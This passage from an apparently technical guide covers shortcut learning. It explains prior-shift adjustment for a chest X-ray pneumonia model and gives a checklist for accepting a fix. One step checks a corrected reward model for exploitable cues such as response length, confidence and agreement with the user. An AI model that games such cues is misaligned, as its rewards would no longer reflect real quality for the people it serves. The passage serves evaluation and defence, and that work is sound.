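to the log odds of the label. If the share of NIH images with pneumonia rose from 1.2% to 5%, for instance, a calibrated model's odds for every NIH image should be multiplied by about 4.3. This assumes that the disease looks the same as before and that the hospital still labels it in the same way. A model that infers the hospital from pixels offers no such adjustment.

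Source records are worth keeping even when the model doesn't receive them, because most tests for a shortcut need them.

### A checklist for accepting a fix

1. Repeat every test that exposed the shortcut, on the same examples as before. Recalculate the source-only baseline if the fix changed the data.
2. Score each source separately, and each combination of source and label where there are enough examples. Give the number of examples behind each score.
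3. Test on sources that played no part in training or in choosing the fix.
4. Edit marks that the fix did not target, and compare the effects before and after. A larger effect points to a substitute cue.
5. Check for a reversed bias by separating the cases where the cue points to the right answer from those where it points to the wrong one.
6. If the fix relies on automatic edits, have people check a random sample for changes in content.
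7. For a reward model, use the corrected version to select among many responses or to train a language model briefly. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least two starting models from different families, and tracking length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as correctness.
8. Compare the spread of rewards before and after the correction. Multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the rankings unchanged but alters how strongly training pushes the language model.
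9. Report the accuracy lost on the original mix of sources, along with any training examples discarded.
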